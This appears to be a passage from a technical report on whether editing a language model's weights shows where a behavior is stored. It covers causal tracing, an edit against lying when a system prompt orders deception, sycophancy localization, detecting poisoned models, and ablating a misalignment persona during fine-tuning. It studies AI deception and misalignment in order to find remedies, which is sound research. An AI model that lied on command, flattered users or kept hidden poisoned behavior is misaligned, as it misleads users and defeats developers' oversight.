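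Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they run the noisy prompt again but restore the original MLP outputs at one token in a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

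(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They replaced each fact with a false one by editing different layers in turn, and scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the new answer toward 1. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

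They also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles tracing. Tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained.

The figures are low partly because ROME almost always works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But this success is also a problem for inferring where a fact is stored from where an edit works. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, yet editing within that range still changed those facts.

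The structure of the residual stream suggests why an edit can succeed without showing where a behavior is stored. Suppose a prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and three layers add 0, 5 and 1 units of support for "Paris". An edit that makes the first layer add 8 units for "Rome" changes the answer, and so does the same edit to the third layer. Both edits leave the 6 units for Paris in place, so any context that weakens the new signal by more than 2 units brings the old answer back. Even erasing the fact doesn't require editing the second layer, because the third could subtract what the second adds.

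If edits succeed at nearly every layer, a successful edit at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there. This would be true even if facts do have a location and causal tracing is just a poor way to find it.

### The best edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue that a fair test should compare the best possible edit at each location. They started with a case where the usual evidence looks strong. Kenneth Li and colleagues had made a language model more truthful by editing only 16 of its attention heads. Li's team trained a probe on every head, chose the 16 that best separated truthful from false answers, and steered each one using the difference between its mean activations on truthful and false answers.

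Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA much more than editing 16 random heads the same way, which often had no noticeable effect. The difference was statistically significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and most readers would take it as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

They then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. In each layer, the edit adds the following to the residual stream:

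(a·o) W b

Here o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that writes that output to the stream. Training determines a, which controls how strongly the edit acts on each input, and b, which controls what the edit writes. Setting b to zero for all other heads confined the edit to the chosen ones. The training data were pairs of truthful and false answers, and the objective was to make the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one.

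With this method, editing the 16 chosen heads was about as effective as training the output matrices of all 1,024. But editing 16 random heads was often just as effective. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the fully trained model. Probes were not accurate on any of the five. The chosen heads' earlier advantage therefore seems to come from how Li and colleagues computed the edit. At a head whose activations barely distinguish true from false answers, the difference of means is mostly noise, so adding it has little effect.

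The single-head result is somewhat less surprising than it sounds, because the strength a·o depends on every head in the layer, even when the edit writes through only one. The other heads can therefore affect when the edit takes effect, and a stricter test would also confine a to the edited head. Location still mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match full training. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. These results cover one model and one behavior, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unreliable.

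### An edit against lying on command

Similar doubts apply to edits that change a model's conduct. In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, described a way to make models less willing to lie when ordered to. They took 25 general-knowledge questions and paired an order to answer falsely with an order to answer truthfully. For each input channel of each weight matrix (one coordinate of the vector that the matrix multiplies), they measured the average activity under both orders. The score of a weight w was then

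|w| × (0.27·n_F − 0.73·n_T)

where n_F is the channel's activity under orders to answer falsely and n_T its activity under orders to answer truthfully. With these settings, the score is positive only if the channel is at least 2.7 times as active under the false order. A weight of 0.5 on a channel with activities of 6 and 2 scores 0.08, but if the first activity were 5, the score would be about −0.06. In every matrix, the researchers selected the 4% of weights with the highest scores and multiplied them all by one factor, chosen on separate prompts, which could shrink the weights, delete them or reverse their signs.

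They tested five open models on a benchmark in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. A reply counted as honest if it agreed with what the unedited model said when asked plainly.

| Method | Honest replies, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 63.0% |
| Rival rule for choosing weights | 76.6% |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 77.4% |
| Activation steering | 78.7% |
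| New rule for choosing weights | 84.9% |

The rival rule ranks the weights twice, once with each kind of order, and keeps those near the top of the first ranking but not the second. It achieved about three fifths of the new rule's improvement with almost entirely different weights. At most 4% of the weights chosen by either rule were chosen by both.

The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that one behavior is stored in two separate places. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had positive scores, and the rest of the 4% was padding, mostly weights close to zero. Editing the positive-score weights alone worked as well as the full edit, while editing the padding alone left honesty near its original level. If only 0.1% of the weights matter, the rival selection could contain all of them and they would still add at most 2.5% to the overlap. In the models where 0.8% had positive scores,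 though, the rival must have missed most of them. High overlap doesn't guarantee a similar effect either. In a control experiment, a selection built from differently worded orders to tell the truth shared 91% of its weights with the real one but had practically no effect on lying.

A better comparison is to build the edit twice with different prompts. Selections based on two separate sets of 25 prompts shared only 49% to 58% of the weights that matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits built from three random sets of prompts still gave 84% to 90% honest replies on the validation data, compared with 93% for the original set. So an edit doesn't have to change one particular set of weights. But the choice of weights still matters, because editing random weights of the same size changed the rate of lying by only 0.3 percentage points.

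The positions of the selected weights were also a poor indicator of where the edit took effect. In three of the models, these weights were spread through the network or concentrated near its end, but most of the effect came from the first half of the layers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the important weights act while the model processes the order, before it begins to answer. An edit to a later layer has to undo a decision the model has already made. Yap's experiments with autonomy led to a similar conclusion about steering.

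The main result of the successful edit could also mislead a developer into thinking they had found where the model stores honesty. Editing weights selected using orders to answer wrongly in a story reduced lying by 22.2 points, and using orders to make an honest mistake by 18.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for explicit orders to lie. The edit did not affect lying when the prompt gave the model an incentive to lie but no order. In Llama, an edit built to stop sexist replies on command also made the model more honest under orders to lie. The edited weights seem to have more to do with obeying a certain kind of order than with honesty.

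### One fault, several repairs

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model could make such edits itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to identify what the networks did, repair them, or write new ones without gradient descent, which they call weight-space programming. In their best-known experiment, Astra tried to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it reaches its output limit, better at mathematics. Astra could analyze the weights with code and test its edits on a limited number of practice batches.

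Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of each block's output matrix, changing 0.016% of the model's weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

A tiny edit to an identified direction fixed a specific fault, which on its own would be persuasive evidence for localization. But *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got a similar improvement from edits that shared no weights with Astra's. Claude made all its changes in or near the output layer. It scaled down the final normalization, which adjusts the residual stream just before the model scores the next token. It also made the model less likely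 to write "Wait", which usually began another round of repetition, and more likely to write the marker that ends its reasoning.

| Edit | Where | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, 50 practice batches | MLP outputs in layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9% → 48.1% |
| Claude, 10 batches | Final normalization, outputs in layers 20–23 | 18.5 million | 6.7% → 51.4% |
| Claude, 25 batches | Final normalization, 7 token embeddings | 8,192 | 6.7% → 55.2% |
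| Claude, 50 batches | Final normalization, 5 token embeddings | 6,144 | 6.7% → 58.1% |
| Part of the previous edit | Final normalization only | 1,024 | 6.7% → 20.9% |

A bug led Claude to use different weights for its first edit than for its other two. Claude couldn't save changes to the embeddings, which double as the model's output layer, so it changed the attention and MLP outputs in the last four layers instead, with much the same effect. This edit changed about 3,000 times as many weights as the smallest one. The number of weights in a successful edit can therefore depend more on the method than on how widely the behavior is spread across the network.

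The last row of the table separates out the effect of temperature. When a model picks its next token, it divides the tokens' scores by a number called the temperature, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Suppose the top token leads the next one by 3 points. At a temperature of 0.6, the lead becomes 5, and the odds are about 148 to 1. If an edit multiplies all the scores by 0.6, the lead after division is only 3, and the odds fall to about 20 to 1. This is close to running the original model at a temperature of 1.0, and it makes exact repetition less likely. Kundu found that this temperature effect accounted for 28% to 35% of the improvement on MATH-500 and nearly all of the improvement on a test of following instructions.

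Developers can stop the repetition by changing the temperature, without touching the weights, but this does not show that the repetition was stored in the temperature setting. The repetition occurs only when the model reaches a certain internal state, gives "Wait" a high score, selects it, and then responds to its own text. Preventing any of these steps stops it. Astra and Claude each found steps that could be prevented, which is useful, but neither result shows that the fault is stored in one place.

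The example is also easier to edit than most dispositions would be. Every answer that the unedited Qwen model finished in Kundu's MATH-500 test was correct, so the edits mainly had to let it finish. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra's edit removes an obstacle and adds no mathematical ability. Both studies support this with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself and that neither Astra nor Claude could improve. Maier also points out that Takehi and colleagues made one attempt per budget, and that Astra's edit with 25 batches reached only 14.1%. Kundu also made only one attempt per budget, so the two studies are much better evidence that different repairs exist than that one model is better at finding them.

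*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding, particularly if the model making it can test repeatedly. Anyone who tries enough places will find one where an edit works, whether or not the original mechanism is there.

### Repairs that replace the old behavior

The repaired game policies show that an edit can succeed without correcting the part of the network that went wrong. Takehi and colleagues had a network that controlled a simulated car but never backed the car up before a ramp, which it needed to do to make the jump. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained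 network controls the car after that.

Kundu's own tests used a similar problem, in which a car has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The trained network always pushed right and never reached the top. All five of Claude's edits fixed this, with success rates of at least 99.9%. In each edit, Claude made a single unit compute tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity, so that its output was close to 1 when the car was moving right and −1 when it was moving left. Other edited weights made the network push in the direction the car was already moving.

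This is a textbook solution, and Claude could have written it with no knowledge of the trained network. In four of the edits, the remaining trained units no longer had any influence. In the fifth, which changed only 1.5% of the weights, those units worked as before, but the new ones had much more influence on the output. The old behavior of always pushing right was still in the network, so undoing the edit would bring it back. Claude's edits to a lunar lander that hovered and never landed were of the same kind, and Kundu calls all ten edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". The best lander edit raised the success rate from zero to 85.6% by rebuilding a standard controller from memory.

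An edit of this kind has a precise location even if the behavior it replaces doesn't. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this precision with a network that Astra wrote from scratch to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all its weights. Two language models independently translated the written network into ordinary code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. A complete explanation of an edit covers only what researchers added, though it may lead them to believe that they understand the original behavior equally well.

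The same can be true of edits to language models. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had advanced models edit the weights of weaker ones to teach them tasks. The sparsest edits took MLP neurons that had been nearly inactive and made them respond to the format of the prompt. If an edit against a bad disposition worked this way, it would change neurons that had little to do with the disposition, and it might take effect only on prompts in the right format.

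### Two locations for sycophancy

Kundu also asked Claude to locate a disposition. He fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models on the same questions, each including an answer suggested by the user. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude then had to identify the sycophantic model and say where in the network the two models differed.

Working only from the weights, Claude picked the right model in all six attempts and named attention heads in layers 16 and 17 that copy answer labels to the output. When it could also see which words the heads attended to, it was again right all six times, but named heads in layers 11 and 12 instead. Kundu checked both sets of heads on 200 new prompts. The heads in layers 11 and 12 attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic models. The heads in layers 16 and 17 attended to it only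 slightly more, and failed the test he had set in advance.

Both answers may be partly right. The earlier heads could pick up the suggestion and the later ones write it out, and a test of attention can't detect the second role. Kundu did not ablate the later heads to check. If both sets contribute, editing either one might well stop the sycophancy, and researchers who tried only one would have no reason to suspect the other.

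### Side effects

Since several edits can produce the same result, developers can choose the one that does the least damage. The honesty edit did more damage than activation steering on a broad knowledge test, lowering accuracy by an average of 3.4 points compared with 1.8. In Llama, the honesty edit lowered it by 8.4 points. The edit also lowered scores on an instruction-following test by 6.2 points. In four models, it reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as those in fiction and role-play, by 8 to 29 points. All of these edits had passed the researchers' original check for damage, which mainly measured how well the model predicts ordinary text.

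When the researchers reselected the settings for every method, allowing only those that lowered the knowledge test score by at most 5 points, the edit still produced more honest replies than the best alternative for each model, by 9.9 points on average. They could therefore avoid some of the damage by measuring it, without knowing where honesty is stored.

A small edit isn't necessarily a narrow one. Claude's change to the final normalization affected only 1,024 weights, but it altered the odds of every word the model writes. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, take this into account in a benchmark of 42 tasks for models that read, edit or write weights. Their score is

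S = gain × e^(−2.23·D) × (1 − 0.1·u) × (1 − 0.1·c)

where the gain is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves, D is the drop in performance on other tests, u is the relative size of the edit and c is the share of the computing budget it used. An edit with 80% of the possible gain and a 10-point drop elsewhere scores about 0.64 before the last two penalties. Size can lower the score by at most 10%, while damage can reduce it by much more.

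On the 13 repair tasks, which include fixing sycophancy in a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.57 on the nine it attempted. These figures are lower bounds, because runs that a monitor flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero until someone reviewed them. Even so, Marasini and colleagues report that no model's repair of a language model came close to a fix found by gradient descent. Developers who want to change behavior with little damage may still do better with ordinary training, even if the resulting change is harder to describe.

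### Remnants that an edit leaves behind

An edit that works by outweighing a disposition or blocking its path to the output may leave the disposition intact. The honesty edit shows signs of this in longer conversations. On single prompts in formats not used to build the edit, the edited models were honest 95.8% of the time on average. Results varied widely in conversations with several turns, where the edit raised Llama's honesty from 21.4% to 90.3% but lowered Falcon3-3B's from 58.4% to 51.3% and Phi-4-mini's slightly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that their edit bypasses the model's ability to lie on command rather than removing it.

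When an edited model no longer misbehaves, the disposition could be either gone or blocked, and inspecting the weights may not show which. One set of tasks in WeightBench requires models to make nearly the same distinction, between a skill that a network lacks and one that it has but can't use because something is in the way. The three Claude models in the benchmark scored about as well as random guessing on these tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower.

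Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to find deliberately corrupted models using only their weights. It picked out a small language model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 attempts, one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10, and a malicious add-on in 23 of 32. But it never found the trigger for the bad behavior or described the behavior itself. An audit like this could warn developers that a model contains something suspicious. To check whether an edit had removed the behavior, they would still have to guess which situations might trigger it.

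## From a direction in the activations to an edit of the weights

Developers would have less to guess about if they could identify the structure a bad disposition will use before a model acquires it. To try this, Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training, then tried to control misalignment through that subspace. Interventions on the activations had large effects, but none of the three weight edits did.

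### Finding the subspace in advance

Nadaf first had the model answer questions under a neutral prompt. He then fed each answer back to it twice, once with a system prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and once with a system prompt describing a writer who gives cautious and helpful guidance. Because only the system prompt changed, the difference in the activations reflected the description of the writer.

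He did this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), at 24 layers. For each domain he kept the four directions that best captured the differences, and then measured how far the resulting subspaces overlapped:

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / k

The columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. Each subspace has k dimensions, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. For example, the subspace spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) shares one of its two directions with the subspace spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their overlap is 1/2.

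The subspaces from the four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. A reckless author might also have a different writing style, so Nadaf built a style subspace in a similar way from contrasts such as formal and casual writing. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace only from the finished chat model, so he can't say whether pretraining or later training as an assistant created it.

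For the interventions, he used a version computed separately at layers 18, 24 and 30, with up to four directions at each layer.

### Ablation during and after bad training

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while ablating the subspace at those three layers. He switched the ablation off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned. He also ablated the subspace in a misaligned model that other researchers had trained.

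| | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bad fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Subspace ablated during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace ablated during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Published misaligned model | 27.9% |
| Subspace ablated after training | 17.7% |
| Random subspace ablated after training | 28.2% |

Ablation during training prevented the misalignment completely. It also worked with advice on extreme sports, and the effect lasted through a second pass over the financial data, when 0.02% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without ablation. The subspace partly overlaps with the direction for the model's default assistant character, but removing the overlap before ablation made no difference. The random control is a slightly weak comparison, because a random subspace carries much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does.

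The bigger problem is that the model did not learn the narrow behavior either. It gave bad financial advice 90.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after fine-tuning with ablation. Nadaf measured both kinds of misbehavior with the same alignment score, so anything that improved all the answers would have eliminated both. Reckless financial advice may also be just one part of a reckless character. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still write convincing villains, so his results don't show whether the ablation prevented a bad disposition or damaged the model's ability to represent bad characters at all.

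Insecure code makes a cleaner test because researchers can check the code separately from the model's answers to other questions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which learns a low-rank change to each weight matrix. Ablating a persona direction during training reduced misaligned answers to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Each figure comes from one training run and the rates are low, but the results suggest that preventing broad misalignment need not stop the model from writing insecure code.

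Steering a model away from a persona during training, instead of ablating the persona direction, can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. They attribute the rise to training changing the weights to compensate for the steering. For example, if the bad advice is easiest to produce with a persona reading of 2 and steering subtracts 4, training can raise the weights' contribution to 6, and the reading is then 6 when the steering stops. Ablation creates no such pressure to compensate, because it sets the reading to zero at that point regardless of the weights' contribution.

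Drake and Eberstadt call this the mirror image of preventative steering, a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues that adds the unwanted trait during training.

### Producing misalignment in the untouched model

Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the original model, which had had no bad training. He measured the dose as the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation. Misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a dose of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers. Much stronger doses mostly produced incoherent text.

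The subspace can therefore cause misalignment, and blocking it during training prevents misalignment from forming. But ablating it after training removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the trained model may also express the disposition by other routes, or that his ablation after training may have been weaker than the one during training.

Directions taken from a model that is already misaligned seem to work better. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% by ablating such a direction in one band of layers, and to 3.1% by ablating it in every layer, though the answers became less coherent. In an experiment Nadaf describes, Anna Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment from 17% to 0.25% by ablating one direction at every layer, and to 4% by ablating it at a single layer. The models and tests differ, but much of the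 misalignment that remained in Nadaf's own experiment could be due to his choice of directions and layers.

It is less clear whether one direction would work for every kind of bad training. Soligo's direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. But ablating a direction taken from a code-trained model did not remove the misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model. They compared persona directions from four kinds of bad data, after rescaling the activations so that directions in which all activations vary a lot would not dominate the comparison. The highest cosine similarity was 0.27, between code and medicine, and the others were between 0.03 and 0.12. Without the rescaling, the similarity between finance and sports was 0.57 instead of 0.04, so estimates of how much the personas share depend heavily on how similarity is measured.

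### Three weight edits that failed

All three of Nadaf's weight edits remove persona directions from the output matrices of attention and MLP blocks, using the projection W' = W − r(rᵀW) or its equivalent for several directions. To measure the effect, he compared the log-probabilities of fixed misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions. He did not have the edited models generate answers.

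| Edit | Model edited | Weights edited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the disposition but keep the ability to portray villains | Original chat model | Six output matrices | Portraying villains suffered more than misalignment, though the difference could be chance |
| Subtract the persona component of the fine-tuning | Three misaligned models | The changes fine-tuning made to the output matrices | Little effect on misalignment |
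| Stop blocks from writing to the subspace | Original chat model | Six output matrices | Injection caused misalignment at the same dose as before |

For the first edit, Nadaf extracted one direction for being a misaligned assistant and others for quoting a villain while remaining a helpful assistant. The first direction overlapped very little with the others, and he removed the overlap. If the disposition to be misaligned and the ability to portray it were separate in the weights, editing out what remained of the first direction should have reduced misalignment much more than it harmed the portrayal of villains. It did not, but this was the least sensitive of the three experiments.

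The subtraction is closest to what a developer would want because it started from misaligned models. It removed the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that wrote to the persona subspace. In two of the three models, the narrow behavior fell more than the broad misalignment did, and in the third the difference was small and uncertain.

### Why the persona component was so small

The part that Nadaf subtracted made up only 0.3% of the weight change, measured by the sum of the squared entries. The combined subspace had 12 dimensions out of 5,120, so a random subspace of the same size would contain about 0.23%. Fine-tuning had made the models more misaligned, but the share of the weight change in the subspace that controls misalignment was only slightly larger than expected by chance.

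This can happen because a change in one place can alter what a later layer writes. In the formality example from the start of the report, the embedding was (2, 1, 3) and the two neurons responded only to the third coordinate. If fine-tuning changes the embedding to (2, 1, 6) and the neurons' activations double from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, the block now writes 4×(1, 3, 0) + 2×(4, −3, 1) = (12, 6, 2).

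| | Original | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 6) |
| Block's output | (6, 3, 1) | (12, 6, 2) |
| Formality of the stream | 8 | 14 |

The change to the embedding is (0, 0, 3), which has no component along the formality direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting its formality component would therefore remove nothing, even though the change raised the stream's formality from 8 to 14.

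Something similar seems to happen in real models. Soligo and colleagues, as cited by Nadaf, found a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the direction in which a small fine-tuned component wrote and the direction that controlled misalignment. Later layers apparently turned the first signal into the second, since the changes the component caused in those layers grew more similar to the controlling direction, reaching 0.42 by layer 40.

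The calculation of gradients also treats matrices that read from the stream differently from matrices that write to it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, start from the gradient of a matrix with input a and output y = Wa, which is a sum over tokens:

gradient = Σ δ aᵀ

Here δ measures how the loss changes with the output. If a matrix reads from the stream, its input a comes from the stream, so changes to the matrix tend to follow the directions along which activations vary most. If a matrix writes to the stream, δ is in the stream's coordinates, so the changes depend on which outputs would reduce the loss. These need not lie along the directions that best describe the activations.

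A comparison of 14 pairs of models, before and after alignment training, measured how much of each weight change lay along particular directions. For the attention matrices that read from the residual stream, the share of the change in the 50 main directions of their input was about twice what a random change would have. For the matrices that write to the stream, the share in the 50 directions that most strongly affect the next token was 1.10 times the random share. These tendencies are weak, since even twice the random share is only a few percent of a change, and neither set of directions is a persona subspace. But they are another reason not to assume that training changes what a model writes along the same directions that researchers find in its activations.

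How much of the weight change lies along the persona direction also depends on the training method. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, LoRA training on insecure code put 3.7 times as much of its weight change along that direction as chance would, while full fine-tuning put about as much there as along random directions. The change from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice was spread over many components. When they started with only the largest components and added more, misalignment gradually returned to close to its original rate.

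Where training changes a model is a poor guide to where an edit could work, because changes to other matrices can also be effective. When Ruscio and Thompson trained only the attention matrices that read from the stream, they got 83% of the improvement from training all the groups of matrices together. Training only the writing matrices achieved nearly all of that improvement. Edits to reading and writing matrices also had almost equal effects on attention in later layers.

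### What the relapse test measures

Nadaf designed his third edit to distinguish suppression from removal. He projected the persona subspace out of the attention and MLP output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30, then injected the leading persona direction at increasing doses. He expected that if the edit had removed the structure, the model would need a larger dose to become misaligned and would respond less strongly to each increase.

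Neither happened. He counted a relapse as starting when the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers had risen by 4. Both the original and the edited model began to relapse at a dose of 0.15, although he tested doses only in steps of 0.075 and could have missed a small difference. The edited model's response was 21% steeper than the original's. A random direction never caused a relapse, so the result is specific to the persona.

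He also used contrasting prompts to extract the persona directions again from the edited model, and found that about 97% of the new structure lay inside the subspace he had cleared. He had not trained the model in between, so the weights could not have relearned it. The edit changed six of the model's 96 output matrices and did not change the embedding. The other 90 matrices could still write to the subspace, and editing a block at layer 18 does not remove what earlier layers wrote. Blocking six matrices was therefore not enough to keep the persona out of the activations.

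The injection result would probably have been similar even if he had edited every output matrix and the embedding. After the complete edit in the formality example, the stream was (3.2, −2.4, 4), with a formality reading of zero. Injecting 5 units of formality adds (3, 4, 0) and gives (6.2, 1.6, 4), which has a reading of 5. A later neuron that responds to formality will respond to the injected signal as before, because the edit only stopped the network from writing formality to the stream and didn't change how later neurons read it.

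To resist the injection, a model would need changes to its reading matrices as well. The corresponding edit is

W' = W − (Wr)rᵀ

which makes a matrix ignore any component of its input along r. If every matrix that reads the stream had this edit, injecting r would have almost no effect. (It could still have a small one, because models rescale the stream before each block reads it.) But an edit like this could prevent the model from recognizing a reckless author in a document, which it may need to do in order to give good advice. Nadaf did not try it.

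The baseline in this test is an ordinary aligned model that had never been through bad training, yet it became misaligned at the same dose. Susceptibility to injection therefore can't be a remnant of bad training, and even a misaligned model restored exactly to its original state would fail the test. The test does show that the machinery that responds to the persona is intact and could be used again if later training, or an unedited layer, supplied the signal. This is a real failure by the strict definition of removal, which rules out recovery after a small push, but the original chat model fails in the same way.

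A more informative experiment would start from a misaligned model, edit it, and fine-tune it on a few bad examples. If it became misaligned again faster than a model that had never been misaligned, the edit would not have fully removed whatever produced the misalignment. The robot-arm experiments included this kind of comparison, in which an edited model was retrained on a suppressed skill.

Nadaf also tested the edited model with a prompt that made bad behavior look expected, without injecting anything. Nadaf reports in the main text that this pushed the model past the relapse threshold, but reports in an appendix that it did not. Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment is stronger evidence that a prompt can bring back hidden misalignment.

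### Why the equivalence does not settle the matter

Projecting a direction out of every output matrix and the embedding is equivalent to ablating it at every step. Nadaf's ablation worked at least partly while his weight edits failed, and one reason is that he never tested equivalent versions of the two. His ablation removed the subspace from the whole residual stream at three layers, including everything earlier layers had written to it, while his edits to the output matrices only stopped six of them from adding more. The subtraction covered more matrices, but it removed only part of what fine-tuning had added and left in place what the original model wrote to the subspace.

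A complete edit would probably suppress misalignment at least as well as the ablation it reproduces. If the 0.25% misalignment rate that Soligo and colleagues achieved with ablation also holds for a model's other misbehavior, developers could write the same ablation into the weights and get the same rate. Nadaf's results don't rule this out. But if ablation leaves some misalignment because the model can produce it in other ways, the weight edit will leave exactly as much.

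Ablation and weight editing also stop being equivalent once training resumes. Developers can keep an ablation running during training, and it will clear the direction however the weights change. A weight edit only sets the starting point, and gradient descent can restore the direction at the next step. The difference matters because Nadaf's complete success came from ablation during training.

Nadaf tried to reproduce that success by constraining the weights. At every step, he removed the persona component from the gradient of the output matrices, so that training could not change how they wrote to the subspace. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the constraint. The formality example suggests that this may be because the matrices already contain columns that write along the direction, and training can make the model use those columns more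 by changing their inputs. In principle, developers could clear the subspace from every output matrix and the embedding, and then constrain training so that they don't write to it again. That should imitate permanent ablation, at the risk of the same side effects, but he did not test the combination.

### Choosing better weights to edit

Nadaf acknowledges that his three edits all used the same basis, a set of directions found in the activations and applied directly to the output matrices. In an earlier measurement, this basis overlapped at close to chance level with the directions through which weight changes produce misalignment. He had also found a more promising basis, which he calls the write core: eight directions shared by the weight changes in three published misaligned models. When he fine-tuned a new model on bad data, 17.1% of the change to its output matrices lay in the write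 core, about a hundred times the share expected by chance.

He never edited the write core after training, so his results can't show that weight edits fail in general. He did prevent a model from writing to it during training. This reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, but it lowered the model's preference for convincing villainous text over a refusal from 9.31 to 3.50 on his log-probability scale. Blocking a random subspace left that preference at 9.56, so the write core matters for portraying bad characters. Editing it after training might reduce misalignment more, since the model couldn't learn to compensate during training, but it could damage fiction and role-play just as much.

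He also proposes, but did not build, a method that calculates how the persona reading changes with each weight, which takes one backward pass per prompt. It would detect indirect effects. In the formality example, it would pick out the embedding's third coordinate, which the projection misses completely.

Some edits based on activation directions work when researchers apply them more widely. To make words such as the names of capitals less likely, Ruscio and Thompson weakened the output matrices at every layer along directions calculated from the model's final word-prediction matrix. In six of eight aligned models, the probability of the target words fell to between a seventh and a seventeenth of its original value. In another, an OLMo model, the same method had almost no effect, and they could not identify why. Suppressing a few words is also much easier than changing a disposition.

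Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used steering vectors to decide which components to edit and how strongly. They calculated a separate vector for each block from the difference between what it wrote in answers with and without the desired behavior. This gave them directions in which the blocks actually write, whereas Nadaf's came from the accumulated stream. For each attention head or MLP neuron, the change to its output matrix is

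ΔW = λ v kᵀ

where v is the block's steering vector, scaled to length 1, and k is a unit vector that makes the edit act most on the inputs for which the component already writes along v. The strength λ depends on the cosine similarity g between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

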